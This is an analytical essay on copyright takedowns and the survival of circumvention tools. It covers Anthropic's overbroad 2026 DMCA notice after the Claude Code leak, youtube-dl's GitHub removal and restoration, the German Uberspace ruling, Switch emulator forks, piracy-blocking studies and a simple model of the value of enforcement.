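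Anthropic's attempt to contain a leak in 2026 removed lawful forks. On March 31 the company released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and accidentally included a file that let anyone recover the program's source code. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that the leak covered nearly 2,000 files and that copies spread across GitHub within hours. Claude Code was not open source, so people who found the code had no licence to share it. Anthropic sent GitHub a notice that evening.

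Anthropic complained about one repository and listed 96 of its forks. It also stated that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent, and GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica reported that many of these were legitimate forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintained. The person who posted the leaked code had most likely put it in a repository that GitHub already recorded as part of the official project's network. Coders who had never shared the leaked code lost their forks.

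GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories, although Anthropic had listed fewer than 100 of them. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* incorrectly said that Anthropic had issued over 8,100 takedown requests.

A random sample could have revealed the problem. If Anthropic had picked 96 forks at random and found leaked code in every one, it could have been 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 percent of the network was free of it. Even then, up to about 250 lawful repositories would have been at risk. But a complainant naturally starts with copies it already suspects, and those are poor evidence about the other 8,000.

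Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider removals were "not intentional", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic then withdrew its notice except for the one repository and the 96 forks it had listed, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Reversing the wider takedown restored the lawful forks, but it would also restore any unlisted fork that contained the leaked code. Anthropic would have to find those forks and name them individually, along with any re-uploads that had never been in the fork network.

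## Why youtube-dl was restored after its removal

Anthropic withdrew most of its takedown because GitHub had disabled the wrong repositories, but GitHub restored youtube-dl in 2020 even though the complainant, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), had not changed its mind. Youtube-dl, first published in 2006, is a free tool that saves videos from YouTube and more than a thousand other websites. The RIAA, which represents American record companies, had it taken down that October. GitHub restored it 24 days later, and it could still download from YouTube.

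### The notice and the songs in the tests

On October 23, GitHub took down the main youtube-dl repository and the 17 forks listed in the RIAA's notice. Other forks stayed online. The code contained no music, but the RIAA objected that youtube-dl bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of a video's file, and that the developers encouraged people to copy commercial songs.

The RIAA's evidence that youtube-dl encouraged infringement came from a file of automated tests, which developers run to check that a program still works after a change. Some tests used music videos by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop. Such evidence can matter in court. Judge Wood counted similar test searches against Lime Wire, although she also had stronger evidence.

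EFF represented youtube-dl's maintainers and replied to GitHub on November 15. In EFF's *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020), the lawyer Mitchell Stoltz argued that the tests were fair use because they played only a few seconds of each song and kept no permanent copy. The maintainers were replacing the songs anyway, which dealt with the complaint about encouragement but did not change how the program handled the rolling cipher.

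### EFF's case that youtube-dl breaks no lock

Stoltz described the cipher as a set of instructions that YouTube gives to every visitor:

1. When someone opens certain videos, YouTube sends the browser a small program as part of the page. It is written in JavaScript, a language that all ordinary browsers can run.
2. The program calculates a number called a signature.
3. The browser includes the signature in its request for the video, and YouTube sends the stream.

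According to Stoltz, youtube-dl follows the same steps as a browser. It contains no password or secret key, and the stream is not encrypted. He compared YouTube to a door with a foreign-language inscription that gives the word to open it, and argued that travellers who translate the inscription and say the word have not broken in.

Section 1201 defines circumvention as descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a protection measure without the copyright owner's authority. The list does not include using the measure without permission. Stoltz cited an appeals court ruling that entering a publicly available password is not circumvention. On this view, it does not matter that YouTube never approved youtube-dl.

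The law also bans tools that defeat copy controls, so he further argued that the signature does not restrict copying. He said any program that can run YouTube's code receives the stream, whether or not it can save it.

### GitHub's reversal and the new review

GitHub restored youtube-dl the day after EFF's letter and offered to restore the forks it had disabled. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, called Section 1201 "broken", according to TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’*. GitHub said in its *Yout amicus* (2023) that it reversed the removal because of extensive feedback from developers and new facts about how youtube-dl operates.

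GitHub removed youtube-dl before hearing its developers' case. It then set up a process in which engineers and lawyers review circumvention claims. If a claim passes their review, GitHub contacts the repository's owner before disabling anything, tries again if the owner doesn't answer, and lets the owner contest the decision afterwards.

GitHub leaves code online when its reviewers cannot tell whether a circumvention claim is valid, so the complainant has to persuade them. With an ordinary infringement notice, the developer has to object. This difference especially helps tools like youtube-dl, whose legality American courts have not settled.

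GitHub also committed $1 million to a defence fund for developers facing circumvention claims. When it removes a project after a review, it now offers the owner a free consultation with an independent lawyer through the fund. This could help a volunteer write a reply like EFF's for youtube-dl. The offer does not include a promise to pay for a lawsuit, and $1 million would cover little of the cost if several cases went to trial.

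### How the argument has fared in American courts

*Yout v. RIAA* is the most important American case on stream ripping, the saving of a permanent copy of streamed music or video. Yout is a commercial website that, by its own account, uses a version of youtube-dl. The RIAA had persuaded Google to remove many links to Yout from search results, which hurt Yout's advertising income. In October 2020 Yout's operator, Johnathan Nader, sued the RIAA and asked a federal court in Connecticut to declare the service legal.

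Judge Stefan Underhill dismissed Yout's case in 2022. Chambers and Partners' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) explains that he found an access control partly because YouTube's page has no download button and its terms of service say the site restricts users to streaming. He also drew inferences from Yout's account of how people can save a video with an ordinary browser. Critics replied that the lack of a download button is not an access control, and that the same reasoning would threaten many useful tools that work similarly.

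Nader appealed to the Second Circuit, the court that had upheld the injunction against Corley. EFF supported Yout, while GitHub (2023) filed a brief supporting neither party. The judges heard the case on February 5, 2024, and one of them spoke of its "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, and no later decision is known.

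The RIAA's main argument on appeal is that YouTube lets everyone watch a performance but uses the cipher to keep them from accessing the recording itself (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*). Yout relies on a July 2025 ruling about a news aggregator whose software stripped out a newspaper's paywall code. The judge found no circumvention because the newspaper's server had already sent the whole article. YouTube has not joined the case or explained what the cipher is for.

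Yout has also cited *Cox v. Sony*. In reply, the RIAA pointed out that lawful uses are no defence if a tool meets any of Section 1201's three tests, and said that Yout meets all of them. According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, the RIAA relied on Yout's income from downloads and its advertising as a stream recorder. That evidence would not count against the volunteers behind youtube-dl. But if the court decided that getting a file through the cipher is circumvention, they would have a serious problem however modestly they described their program.

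Other courts have meanwhile ruled on the cipher because AI companies downloaded YouTube videos as training data. By May 2026, copyright owners had filed more than twenty lawsuits over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. In April, a New York judge let record companies pursue a claim about the cipher against the music generator Udio (Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026)). A California judge had allowed a similar claim in *Cordova v. Huneault* in January, although anyone could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law*, warned that such rulings let the DMCA displace ordinary copyright law for material already public.

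A case against Suno, another AI music company, tests EFF's argument most directly. Suno said it had downloaded recordings with open-source tools including youtube-dl and its fork yt-dlp. On August 18, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts let the record companies add a circumvention claim. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) rejected the idea that a video cannot have an access control if anyone can watch it free. He reasoned that if film studios gave away a licensed player with every DVD, the encryption on the disc would still control access. By that reasoning, whether YouTube's cipher is an access control depends on whether YouTube's own player has to go through it to reach the file.

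But Saylor also accepted the principle behind EFF's main argument, that a person who uses the authorised process without permission does not circumvent it. He wrote that it was not yet clear whether the two tools use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher, or do something in between. At this stage he had to assume that the record companies' factual allegations were true, so he decided only that their claim was plausible.

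EFF's argument is therefore credible, but a court could well reject it. Its strongest point is that YouTube sends the instructions to any software that requests them, without requiring browser developers to sign an agreement. The record companies' strongest response is the case against VidAngel, which used third-party software to decrypt DVDs. VidAngel could lawfully have watched the discs on a licensed player, but it lost because it accessed the films another way. A court could treat YouTube's player like the licensed DVD player.

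Suno's defence would not be enough to protect youtube-dl's developers. Suno says the cipher controls copying, not access. If so, Suno did not violate Section 1201, which bans supplying tools that defeat copy controls but not using them. The developers supply youtube-dl, so they would still need to show that the cipher does not restrict copying or that youtube-dl does not circumvent it.

### The German case against the project's web host

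The record companies had more success in Germany, where they pursued Uberspace, a small business in Mainz that hosted the project's website, youtube-dl.org. GFF, a German civil liberties group, supported the defence of Uberspace's owner, Jonas Pasche, so that he would not carry the risk alone. According to GFF's *Music Industry v. Uberspace*, the site linked to the code on GitHub but did not contain a copy.

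Uberspace received cease-and-desist letters in 2020, before the RIAA approached GitHub (TorrentFreak's *Youtube-dl’s Hosting Provider Fights Record Labels’ Lawsuit*). Pasche left the site up, and the German branches of Sony, Universal and Warner sued in early 2022. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for them in March 2023. Pasche took the site offline that August, after the companies deposited €20,000 as security, which let them enforce the ruling during his appeal.

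On November 21, 2024, Hamburg's higher regional court rejected the appeal in full. *Urteil des Hanseatischen Oberlandesgerichts* (2024), a statement by the German music industry's trade association, BVMI, says the court held the host liable as a participant in the violation. heise online's *OLG Hamburg* adds that Pasche owes damages in principle for unauthorised downloads by people who got youtube-dl through the site. The court did not allow a further appeal. Pasche could challenge that refusal and was taking legal advice, but no later ruling is known.

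The companies won their case against the web host, but youtube-dl lost only one website. Its developers put up a similar site on GitHub, which already hosted the code.

### Why the same code can be lawful in one country and not another

The German judges assessed whether a protection measure is effective differently, by asking what an average user could do. They found that the average YouTube user cannot easily save a music video's soundtrack as an MP3 file (heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*). Stoltz had criticised similar reasoning in a 2017 Hamburg case that the RIAA cited in its notice. He argued that most people cannot read the code behind a web page but their browsers can, so this test could turn almost any page into a protected work. The American definition depends on how the measure ordinarily works and does not mention the average user.

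The distinction between access and copying also matters less in German law, which follows the European directive in banning the circumvention of both kinds of control. A German court would therefore have little reason to accept Suno's defence.

German and American rules on hosts and links differ too. The Hamburg courts held Uberspace liable because it kept hosting the site after a warning. GFF argued that a host should have to act only against a clear violation, and that this case did not involve one. The record companies would have struggled to meet the stricter test for links that Judge Kaplan set in the New York DVD case, because Uberspace had not written the links and sincerely disputed that youtube-dl was illegal.

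The two countries differ less than they appear to, however. In 2020 GitHub, not an American court, decided that the RIAA had not made its case against youtube-dl, and an American judge could still disagree. The Hamburg ruling bound Uberspace and its owner but not GitHub.

### Why GitHub treated Switch emulators differently

EFF's letter contains the best legal explanation for GitHub's later removals of Switch emulators. Stoltz contrasted YouTube's signature with two other systems: CSS, the encryption on DVDs, and Widevine, a Google system used by subscription services such as Netflix. CSS and Widevine both rely on secret keys that are shared only with companies that agree to protect them. He took no position on how the law applies to those systems, but the Switch clearly resembles them because it also relies on secret keys. A reviewer could therefore accept both EFF's defence of youtube-dl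 and Nintendo's claim against Yuzu.

Nintendo also had a more useful precedent, the US judgment against Yuzu, whereas the RIAA's 2020 notice relied on a German court ruling. Because the Yuzu judgment came from a settlement, GitHub's reviewers could reasonably have found the legal question doubtful and left the emulators online. GitHub has not publicly explained why it saw no such doubt.

youtube-dl may have been restored partly because its maintainers still ran the project and had EFF to respond for them. By contrast, the original developers of Yuzu and Ryujinx had already agreed to stop, and the owners of the remaining copies were mostly volunteers with no company behind them.

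GitHub also had more to gain from defending youtube-dl. Journalists and human rights groups used the program to save eyewitness videos, and many of the people who protested its removal were GitHub users. A broad definition of circumvention could also have endangered other software on the site, since many programs read web pages much as youtube-dl does, while few decrypt console games.

The secret keys probably explain most of the difference, because Nintendo could have pointed to them however well someone had defended the emulators. Defence and public pressure explain more of what happened in 2020. GitHub removed youtube-dl, then restored it under the same law, with the code that handled the cipher unchanged, after developers had protested and a lawyer had explained how the program worked.

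A funded defence does not guarantee such a result. With GFF's support, Uberspace kept the project's website online for about three years after the first demand and was heard in two courts, but lost.

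## What happens to users and developers when one of several tools closes

The Hamburg ruling left youtube-dl available on GitHub. If a closure removes the most widely used source, users can look for a substitute, pay for a licensed service or give up. No published study appears to examine these choices for emulators or video downloaders, but economists have studied them for piracy websites, using software that recorded the browsing of thousands of paid volunteers.

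### One blocked site, then dozens

British courts ordered the country's six largest internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared what people did after each order. The films stayed online, and a determined user could still reach a blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

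Nearly everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers couldn't compare people with and without them. They instead compared people by how often they had visited the sites before the block, because frequent visitors lost the most and people who had never visited lost nothing. If the habits of heavy and light users had been following similar trends, and heavy users' habits then changed more, the block was the likely cause. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences.

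The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. Each extra monthly visit to the blocked sites before the order predicted a 1.04 percent rise in later visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix. The figure was 1.69 percent among people who stayed in the panel for all seven months. These estimates imply that visits to paid services rose by an average of 7 to 12 percent among people who had used the blocked sites.

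| Sites blocked | Fall in visits to blocked sites | Effect on other piracy sites | Effect on paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 80 to 95% | More visits to torrent sites | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites, 2013 | 80 to 90% | Fewer visits to file hosts, no fall for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | 88% | Fewer visits | Up 7 to 12% |

The rise in paid streaming was small in absolute terms. The affected users visited paid services about 2.4 times a month after the 2014 blocks, so the increase was roughly one extra visit every four to six months.

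Users of The Pirate Bay didn't replace all their lost visits. The heaviest users' visits to the site fell from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. They may still have downloaded as much as before, because one visit can lead to several downloads. Any move to paid services lasted a month at most.

Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites works because users then have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how to use it and risk picking up malware. Their evidence is that the 2013 blocks reduced visits to unblocked file hosts but not to unblocked torrent sites. If users had stopped out of fear of the law, visits to both should have fallen. Many of the blocked sites were lists of links to the file hosts, so it is more likely that people could no longer find the files.

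Some of the difference between the three years, though, may come from improved paid services rather than the number of sites blocked. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, only a few months before the Pirate Bay block, and by late 2013 paid streaming was much more familiar. The 2013 result is also based on ten groups of users rather than individual records, and it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold under the researchers' most conservative test.

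The researchers followed users for only three months after each block, so they could not tell whether people later found new piracy sites. Their research centre receives gifts from the American film studios' trade association. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees the right to publish results regardless of what they show.

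### How German viewers replaced kino.to

German police seized the streaming site kino.to on June 8, 2011, a stronger measure than blocking it. The site had about 79 percent of the visits to unlicensed video streaming sites in Germany. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) followed 5,000 internet users in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout 2011. The last three countries were the comparison group because almost nobody outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to.

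After the seizure, former kino.to users cut their visits to unlicensed streaming sites by about 27 percent compared with the foreign users. If none of them had moved to another site, visits should have fallen by much closer to 79 percent. Across all German participants, including those who had never used kino.to, visits fell by only 4.5 percent. The economists found no clear overall shift to cinemas, DVDs or licensed online services. Germans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like Netflix, so the result might have been different a few years later.

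Kino.to was easy to replace because it stored almost none of the films. It listed links to copies on outside file hosts, and most of those copies stayed online. Four weeks after Kino.to closed, a new site, kinoX.to, appeared and immediately took about 20 percent of the market. A month later, kinoX.to and an older rival, movie2k.to, each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the remaining third.

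Aguiar and colleagues measured this change with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sites' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one site has the whole market. The index fell from about 6,500 before the seizure to about 3,000 at the end of the year. By then, police would have had to seize several sites to match the effect of the June raid.

Removing the files themselves seems to work better. Danaher and colleagues cite research that found digital film revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent after American authorities shut down the file host Megaupload in January 2012.

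How kino.to's users responded to the seizure also depended on whether they already knew other unlicensed streaming sites. About 43 percent had visited such sites before the seizure, and they increased their visits to them more than the rest did. Those who had relied on kino.to alone visited cinema websites 2.6 percent more.

Germans who had never used the piracy site kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35 percent. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. The estimate is based on only 100 readers, though, and people who choose to read about a piracy site may already have been curious about piracy.

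### Why installed software is different

Unlike a website, a program installed on someone's own computer keeps running after the project behind it closes. GitHub's removals of Switch emulators in August 2026 (Nintendo Life, *Nintendo Wipes Out Hundreds Of Switch Emulator Repositories*, 2026) therefore mostly affected new users and people who wanted a later version. A study that followed emulator users for three months might find almost no effect, even if many of them later stopped using the program because nobody was fixing it.

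The licensed alternatives also differ in price. A Netflix subscription in Britain cost £6.99 to £9.99 a month at the time of the blocking study, while a Switch cost hundreds of pounds without any games. Some emulator users already own the console and the games. We therefore can't use the British figures to estimate how many extra consoles Nintendo sold by closing Yuzu.

The finding that closing one tool does little if users know of another probably does apply to emulators. Nintendo stopped Yuzu in March 2024 and Ryujinx seven months later, so Yuzu's users had a well-known substitute for those seven months. Coverage of a closure can also direct people to the next tool, as it did with kino.to. When Sudachi, a fork of Yuzu, ended in August 2025, Android Authority's *Switch emulator Sudachi is no more* (2025) reported the developer's advice to switch to Eden.

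### Fixed and changing targets

How long an abandoned program stays useful depends mostly on whether the thing it works with changes. DVDs hardly change, because film studios want new discs to play on machines people bought in the 1990s, and those machines couldn't play discs with new encryption. VideoLAN can therefore go for years between releases of libdvdcss, its DVD decryption library.

A program can stay in use long after its development ends. The British developer of DVD Decrypter, a free Windows program, stopped work under legal pressure in June 2005. The source code was never public, so nobody else could take over. People still used the final version many years later. It worked on ordinary discs but failed on some newer ones because studios had added new copy protection.

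Blu-ray's designers made it possible for the organisation that licenses the format's encryption to withdraw a compromised player's keys, so they won't open discs made afterwards. A copying program that depends on those keys can still read older discs, but it needs updates for new ones.

An emulator remains partly useful after its project closes. A game that runs on Yuzu's last version should keep running on the same PC, but a later game may use features of the console that Yuzu's developers never needed to imitate. Few new games come out once the manufacturer stops supporting a console. This has helped the successors of Citra, the 3DS emulator that closed along with Yuzu, because Nintendo stopped making the 3DS in 2020. Two forks of Citra merged to form Azahar, whose developers can concentrate on improving how old games run. EmuNations' *Azahar Updates* lists a release from September 2026.

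A tool for downloading from YouTube is much harder to keep working, because YouTube can change its website at any time, and a single change can break the downloader for everyone.

### How yt-dlp overtook youtube-dl

Youtube-dl survived the RIAA's takedown notice in 2020, but its fork yt-dlp soon became the leading version. The legal dispute probably wasn't the main reason, since some contributors had already started a fork, youtube-dlc, before the notice because they thought youtube-dl's development was slowing down. A developer known as pukkandan then based yt-dlp on youtube-dlc and released the first version in January 2021. The takedown may have discouraged youtube-dl's maintainers further, but they had won, and no agreement or court order stopped them from continuing.

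Youtube-dl published a stable release in December 2021 and didn't publish another for years. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke that version. A maintainer fixed the problem in the source code, but people who had installed the stable release kept getting an error until they found a development build or switched to yt-dlp. GitHub hosted youtube-dl throughout, so the repository looked safe even though the version most people had installed no longer worked on YouTube, its most important website.

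yt-dlp's maintainers have had to work constantly to avoid the same problem, and published more than twenty stable releases in 2025. The program had used a small built-in interpreter to run the parts of YouTube's JavaScript that it needed, but in September 2025 the maintainers warned that YouTube's code was becoming too complex for it. From November, users needed a separate JavaScript engine, similar to the one inside a web browser, for full YouTube support.

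Using a separate program saves yt-dlp's maintainers from imitating a browser's engine themselves, but it gives users another program to install and keep up to date. It also makes yt-dlp depend on software that other people maintain.

An open licence makes it easier for forks to share this work. Youtube-dl's remaining maintainer has adapted fixes from yt-dlp, so the older project has benefited from the newer one's larger group of volunteers. But somebody still has to write each fix. If yt-dlp's maintainers all stopped, thousands of copies of its code would survive, but most would probably stop working on YouTube within months.

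### What became of Yuzu's forks

The settlement barred Tropic Haze's members from distributing similar software, so Yuzu's forks started without the people who knew the code best. The forks' developers had the source code and its history, but lacked the company's subscription income and paid programmers.

Sudachi depended on one person, Jarrod Norwell, according to Notebookcheck's *Another popular Nintendo Switch emulator bites the dust*. Norwell stopped work on it in August 2025 to concentrate on Folium, an emulation app for iPhones and iPads. One of Nintendo's takedown notices had removed a copy of Ryujinx that Norwell posted, according to Read Only Memo's *So Nintendo's really gonna just keep on DMCAing Switch emulator forks, huh*. But Android Authority reported that Nintendo was mostly not the reason Sudachi ended. The last version stayed online.

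Android Authority's *An exciting new Switch emulator launches tomorrow* (2025) reported that Eden's developers had worked on Citron and left after internal disputes. In this case, the split produced a stronger project. Eden's first version came out in May 2025, and by the following January Android Authority was describing it as in "very active development".

Citron, like Eden, set up its own Git server. Retro Replay, a website that lists emulator releases, recorded new builds of a version called Citron-NEO on April 29 and 30, 2026. It is too early to tell how much GitHub's removals that November slowed the project.

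Eden has also attracted outside developers. In September 2026, one of them released a version for modified PlayStation 5 consoles that could run *Cuphead* at 60 frames per second, according to *This new emulator lets you play Switch games on your PlayStation 5* (Gangwar, 2026). The developer of Eden-NX2, the fork that can run some Switch 2 games, keeps its code on Eden's server. The server thus helps other projects survive too, but it gives Nintendo a single target.

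Suyu's developers released version 0.0.4 in mid-September 2026 and archived the repository, making it read-only. TechPowerUp's *Nintendo Switch Emulator Gets "Native" PC Performance, But Future Development Ends* blamed pressure from Nintendo for the closure, but this seems to be a guess based on what had happened to other emulators.

Less than two weeks later, a developer called dougchansan released Suyu 0.0.11 from a different GitHub account. Rob (2026), in *Suyu v0.0.11 adds Steam game exports and static AOT speed boosts*, reports that it raised the speed of *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* on one Windows PC from 24 to 56 frames per second. It also had Mac support and an experimental Android version, both of which Harper had found missing from the supposedly final release.

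One team closed its project, and the name and code continued elsewhere. It isn't clear whether dougchansan had worked with the earlier developers, or how much the 2026 program had in common with the Suyu of 2024, since PlayGround.ru's *Разработчики эмулятора suyu внедрили рекомпилятор для запуска игр с Nintendo Switch* describes version 0.0.4 as a fork of both Eden and Yuzu.

### How long the lost expertise took to replace

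Release dates roughly indicate how long Nintendo's actions delayed development. Eden appeared fourteen months after Yuzu closed, but Ryujinx was still in full development for the first seven of them. Users therefore lacked a leading Switch emulator for about seven months, from October 2024 to May 2025, and smaller forks continued to publish updates during that time.

The delay wasn't shorter because learning how a large emulator works can take a skilled programmer months, even though copying Yuzu's code took seconds. Most of the early forks didn't last. Read Only Memo suggested that the newer forks might be "the ones that will actually stick", and singled out Ryubing, a successor to Ryujinx whose maintainers were adding features as well as fixing bugs.

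Release counts can be a misleading measure of recovery, because one team can publish nightly builds that change only menus and colours while another spends six months on one difficult problem. Eden-NX2's support for some Switch 2 games is better evidence that other people have learned to work on the code.

According to TechSpot, the developer of Eden-NX2 used AI to write some of the code, and the Switch 2 was similar enough to the original Switch that much of the existing emulator still worked. If AI systems can explain an unfamiliar program and write fixes for it, losing the original developers should matter less than it did in 2024. But Eden-NX2 is only one example, and the similarity between the consoles made it an unusually favourable one.

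### Knowing which copy to trust

Users also need to know that the copy they download is safe. While Yuzu was active, they could download it from its official website, run by a team with years of public work behind it. Nintendo took over that web address in the settlement. Someone looking for a successor now has to choose among several names, hosts and anonymous developers.

A familiar name isn't enough for users to decide whether to trust a tool. A user who trusted the Suyu team in early September 2026 had to decide by the end of the month whether to trust dougchansan too. An Eden package on Snapcraft, an app store for Linux, is labeled "Kyu version", which suggests that someone outside the main team prepared it. Snapcraft's *Eden emulator [Kyu version]* shows an update on October 29, 2026, but users can't tell from a recent date whether Eden's developers checked the package.

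TechSpot reported in autumn 2026 that people searching GitHub for PlayStation 5 emulators were downloading malware instead. Attackers can use the same method with any tool that no longer has an official download page, because users expect to find it under an unfamiliar account.

Eden's own website and built-in updater reduce this problem, because existing users don't need to search for each new version. Norwell's recommendation also helped, because people who trusted Sudachi heard about Eden from Sudachi's developer. Tropic Haze's closing statement for Yuzu named no successor, and its members could hardly have recommended one after the settlement.

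## Which factors separate suppressed tools from surviving ones

Yuzu's users had to look for a successor when the project closed, while VLC remains available even though it also bypasses encryption to play DVDs. The table compares tools that had different outcomes. Tools with the same letter do much the same job, except in the last two rows, which describe one program in two places.

"Funded defence" means someone paid lawyers to contest the claim. The last three columns describe the original project, not its forks, and "use" refers to copies people already had.

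| Tool | Named operator | Income | Evidence of unlawful purpose | Reachable host | Jurisdiction | Funded defence | Need for updates | Hosting | Development | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. RealDVD | Company | Sales | Some | Yes | US | Yes | Low | Lost | Ended | Unclear |
| A. libdvdcss | Non-profit | No sales | Some | Own server | France | Not needed | Low | Kept | Continues | Continues |
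| B. LimeWire | Company | About $20m in 2006 | Strong | Yes | US | Yes | Low | Lost | Ended | Restricted |
| B. FrostWire | Company | Little in 2010 | Some | Yes | US | Not needed | Low | Kept | Continues | Continues |
| B. µTorrent | Company | Advertising | Little | Yes | US | Not needed | Low | Kept | Continued | Continued |
| C. eDonkey2000 | Company | Advertising and sales | Untested | Yes | US | No | Low | Lost | Ended | Restricted |
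| C. eMule | Volunteers | Little | Untested | Unclear | Outside US | Not needed | Low | Kept | Slowed | Continued |
| D. popcorntime.io | Identified people | Unclear | Strong | Yes | Canada | Unclear | Medium | Lost | Interrupted | Unclear |
| D. Its main rival | Anonymous | Unclear | Strong | No | Unclear | Not needed | Medium | Kept | Continued | Continued |
| E. Yuzu | Company | $30,000 a month | Strong | Yes | US | No | High | Lost | Ended | Continued |
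| E. Ryujinx | One lead developer | Small | Little | Yes | Brazil | Unclear | High | Lost | Ended | Continued |
| E. Cemu | One lead developer | $25,000 to $34,000 a month at peak | Some | Yes | Unclear | Not needed | Low since 2017 | Kept | Continued | Continued |
| F. Suyu | Unclear | Unclear | Untested | Yes | Unclear | None known | High | Lost on GitHub | Team stopped | Continued |
| F. Eden | Volunteers | Donations | Untested | Own server | Unclear | None known | High | Lost on GitHub and Google Play, kept on own server | Continues | Continues |
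| G. youtube-dl on GitHub | Volunteers | None | Some | Yes | US | Yes | Very high | Restored | Slowed | Many moved to yt-dlp |
| G. youtube-dl's website | Web host | Hosting business | Some | Yes | Germany | Yes | Low | Lost | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### Factors that fail to predict the outcome

Most of the tools that closed had an operator the rights holder could identify, and several of those operators made good money. Income makes a tool more attractive to sue, but it doesn't reliably predict which tools close. µTorrent survived although it came from an American company with advertising income, and so did Cemu, which earned about as much as Yuzu. Ryujinx closed although it had far fewer backers and no company behind it.

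Evidence of unlawful purpose best explains why LimeWire closed and µTorrent didn't. It can't explain why one Popcorn Time fork outlasted another, and for DVD software it would predict the opposite of what happened. Computerwoche's *Video Player's DVD-Copying Feature May Run Afoul of MPAA*, written while RealNetworks was still in court, reported that VLC could also copy a DVD to a hard drive. VideoLAN, unlike RealNetworks, had no licence for CSS. Wendy Seltzer, a lawyer specialising in the DMCA, told Computerwoche that under the ruling against Corley, a tool that bypasses CSS without authorisation is illegal however people use it.

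*Is VLC legal in all countries?*, a VideoLAN Wiki page by the project's own volunteers, answers "Probably not", though it adds that there had been no court cases about VLC. The studios therefore sued the company with the better legal argument and left VLC alone.

Being based in France helped VideoLAN, but French law was not obvious even to experts. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, had told audiences for years that merely having such software was a crime in France. His *Correcting My Mistake about French Law* explained that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had introduced exceptions and that people could distribute the software legally. Being outside the United States did not protect some other projects. The developer of Ryujinx lived in Brazil and still agreed to stop, and youtube-dl lost its website in Germany while its code stayed on an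 American host.

A funded defence has a mixed record too. It helped youtube-dl on GitHub but not in Hamburg, and RealNetworks and Lime Wire could both afford lawyers but lost. Eden's developers say they had taken legal steps to protect the project before Nintendo's notice arrived in February 2026, but that GitHub never replied to their counterclaims and closed the repository (Android Authority, *Switch emulator Eden is surviving life after Nintendo kicked it off GitHub*, 2026).

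The factors predict outcomes better when hosting, development and continued use are considered separately. Whether a tool stays hosted depends mostly on whether the rights holder can reach the host and whether the host accepts the claim, though a cautious distributor such as Debian may exclude a tool before anyone makes a claim. Whether development continues depends more on whether the rights holder can pressure someone the project can't easily replace. A tool's need for updates has little to do with who gets sued, but it largely determines how long people can keep using the tool after its developers stop.

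Whether Nintendo was still selling the emulated console also separates Yuzu and Ryujinx from Cemu. This affects how much a rights holder gains by taking action against an emulator.

### What a lawsuit is worth

A simple model of that decision compares the expected gain from acting with the expected cost:

*V* = *p*[*u*(1 − *s*)*v* + *D*] − *qL* − *c*

- *V* is the net value of acting. If it is negative, the enforcer does better to leave the tool alone.
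- *p* is the chance that the action succeeds.
- *u* is the number of users, and *s* is the share of them who would switch to a substitute.
- *v* is the enforcer's gain from each user who stops.
- *D* is the value of deterring other people.
- *q* is the chance of a ruling that helps future defendants, and *L* is the cost of that ruling to the enforcer.
- *c* is the cost of the action.

In an example with invented figures, a console maker is considering two emulators with 100,000 users each, one run by a company and the other by anonymous volunteers. If either closed, 90 percent of its users would switch to something else, so the console maker would stop only 10,000 people. It would gain $60 from each of them, or $600,000 in total. There is a 5 percent chance of an adverse ruling, which would cost $5 million.

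| | Named company | Anonymous fork |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gain from users stopped, *u*(1 − *s*)*v* | $0.6m | $0.6m |
| Deterrence, *D* | $2m | $0.1m |
| Expected gain | $2.34m | $0.14m |
| Expected cost of an adverse ruling, *qL* | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Cost of action, *c* | $0.5m | $0.8m |
| **Net value, *V*** | **+$1.59m** | **−$0.91m** |

The console maker should sue the company and ignore the fork, even though the two programs have the same number of users and could contain the same code.

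Anonymity is only part of the reason the volunteers' fork survives. Even if an investigator identified them and the chance of success rose to 0.9, suing them would still lose $420,000, because a victory over a little-known fork would deter few other people. Suing the company is worthwhile only because it would deter others. Without that deterrence, the suit would lose $210,000, since most of the company's users would switch to another emulator.

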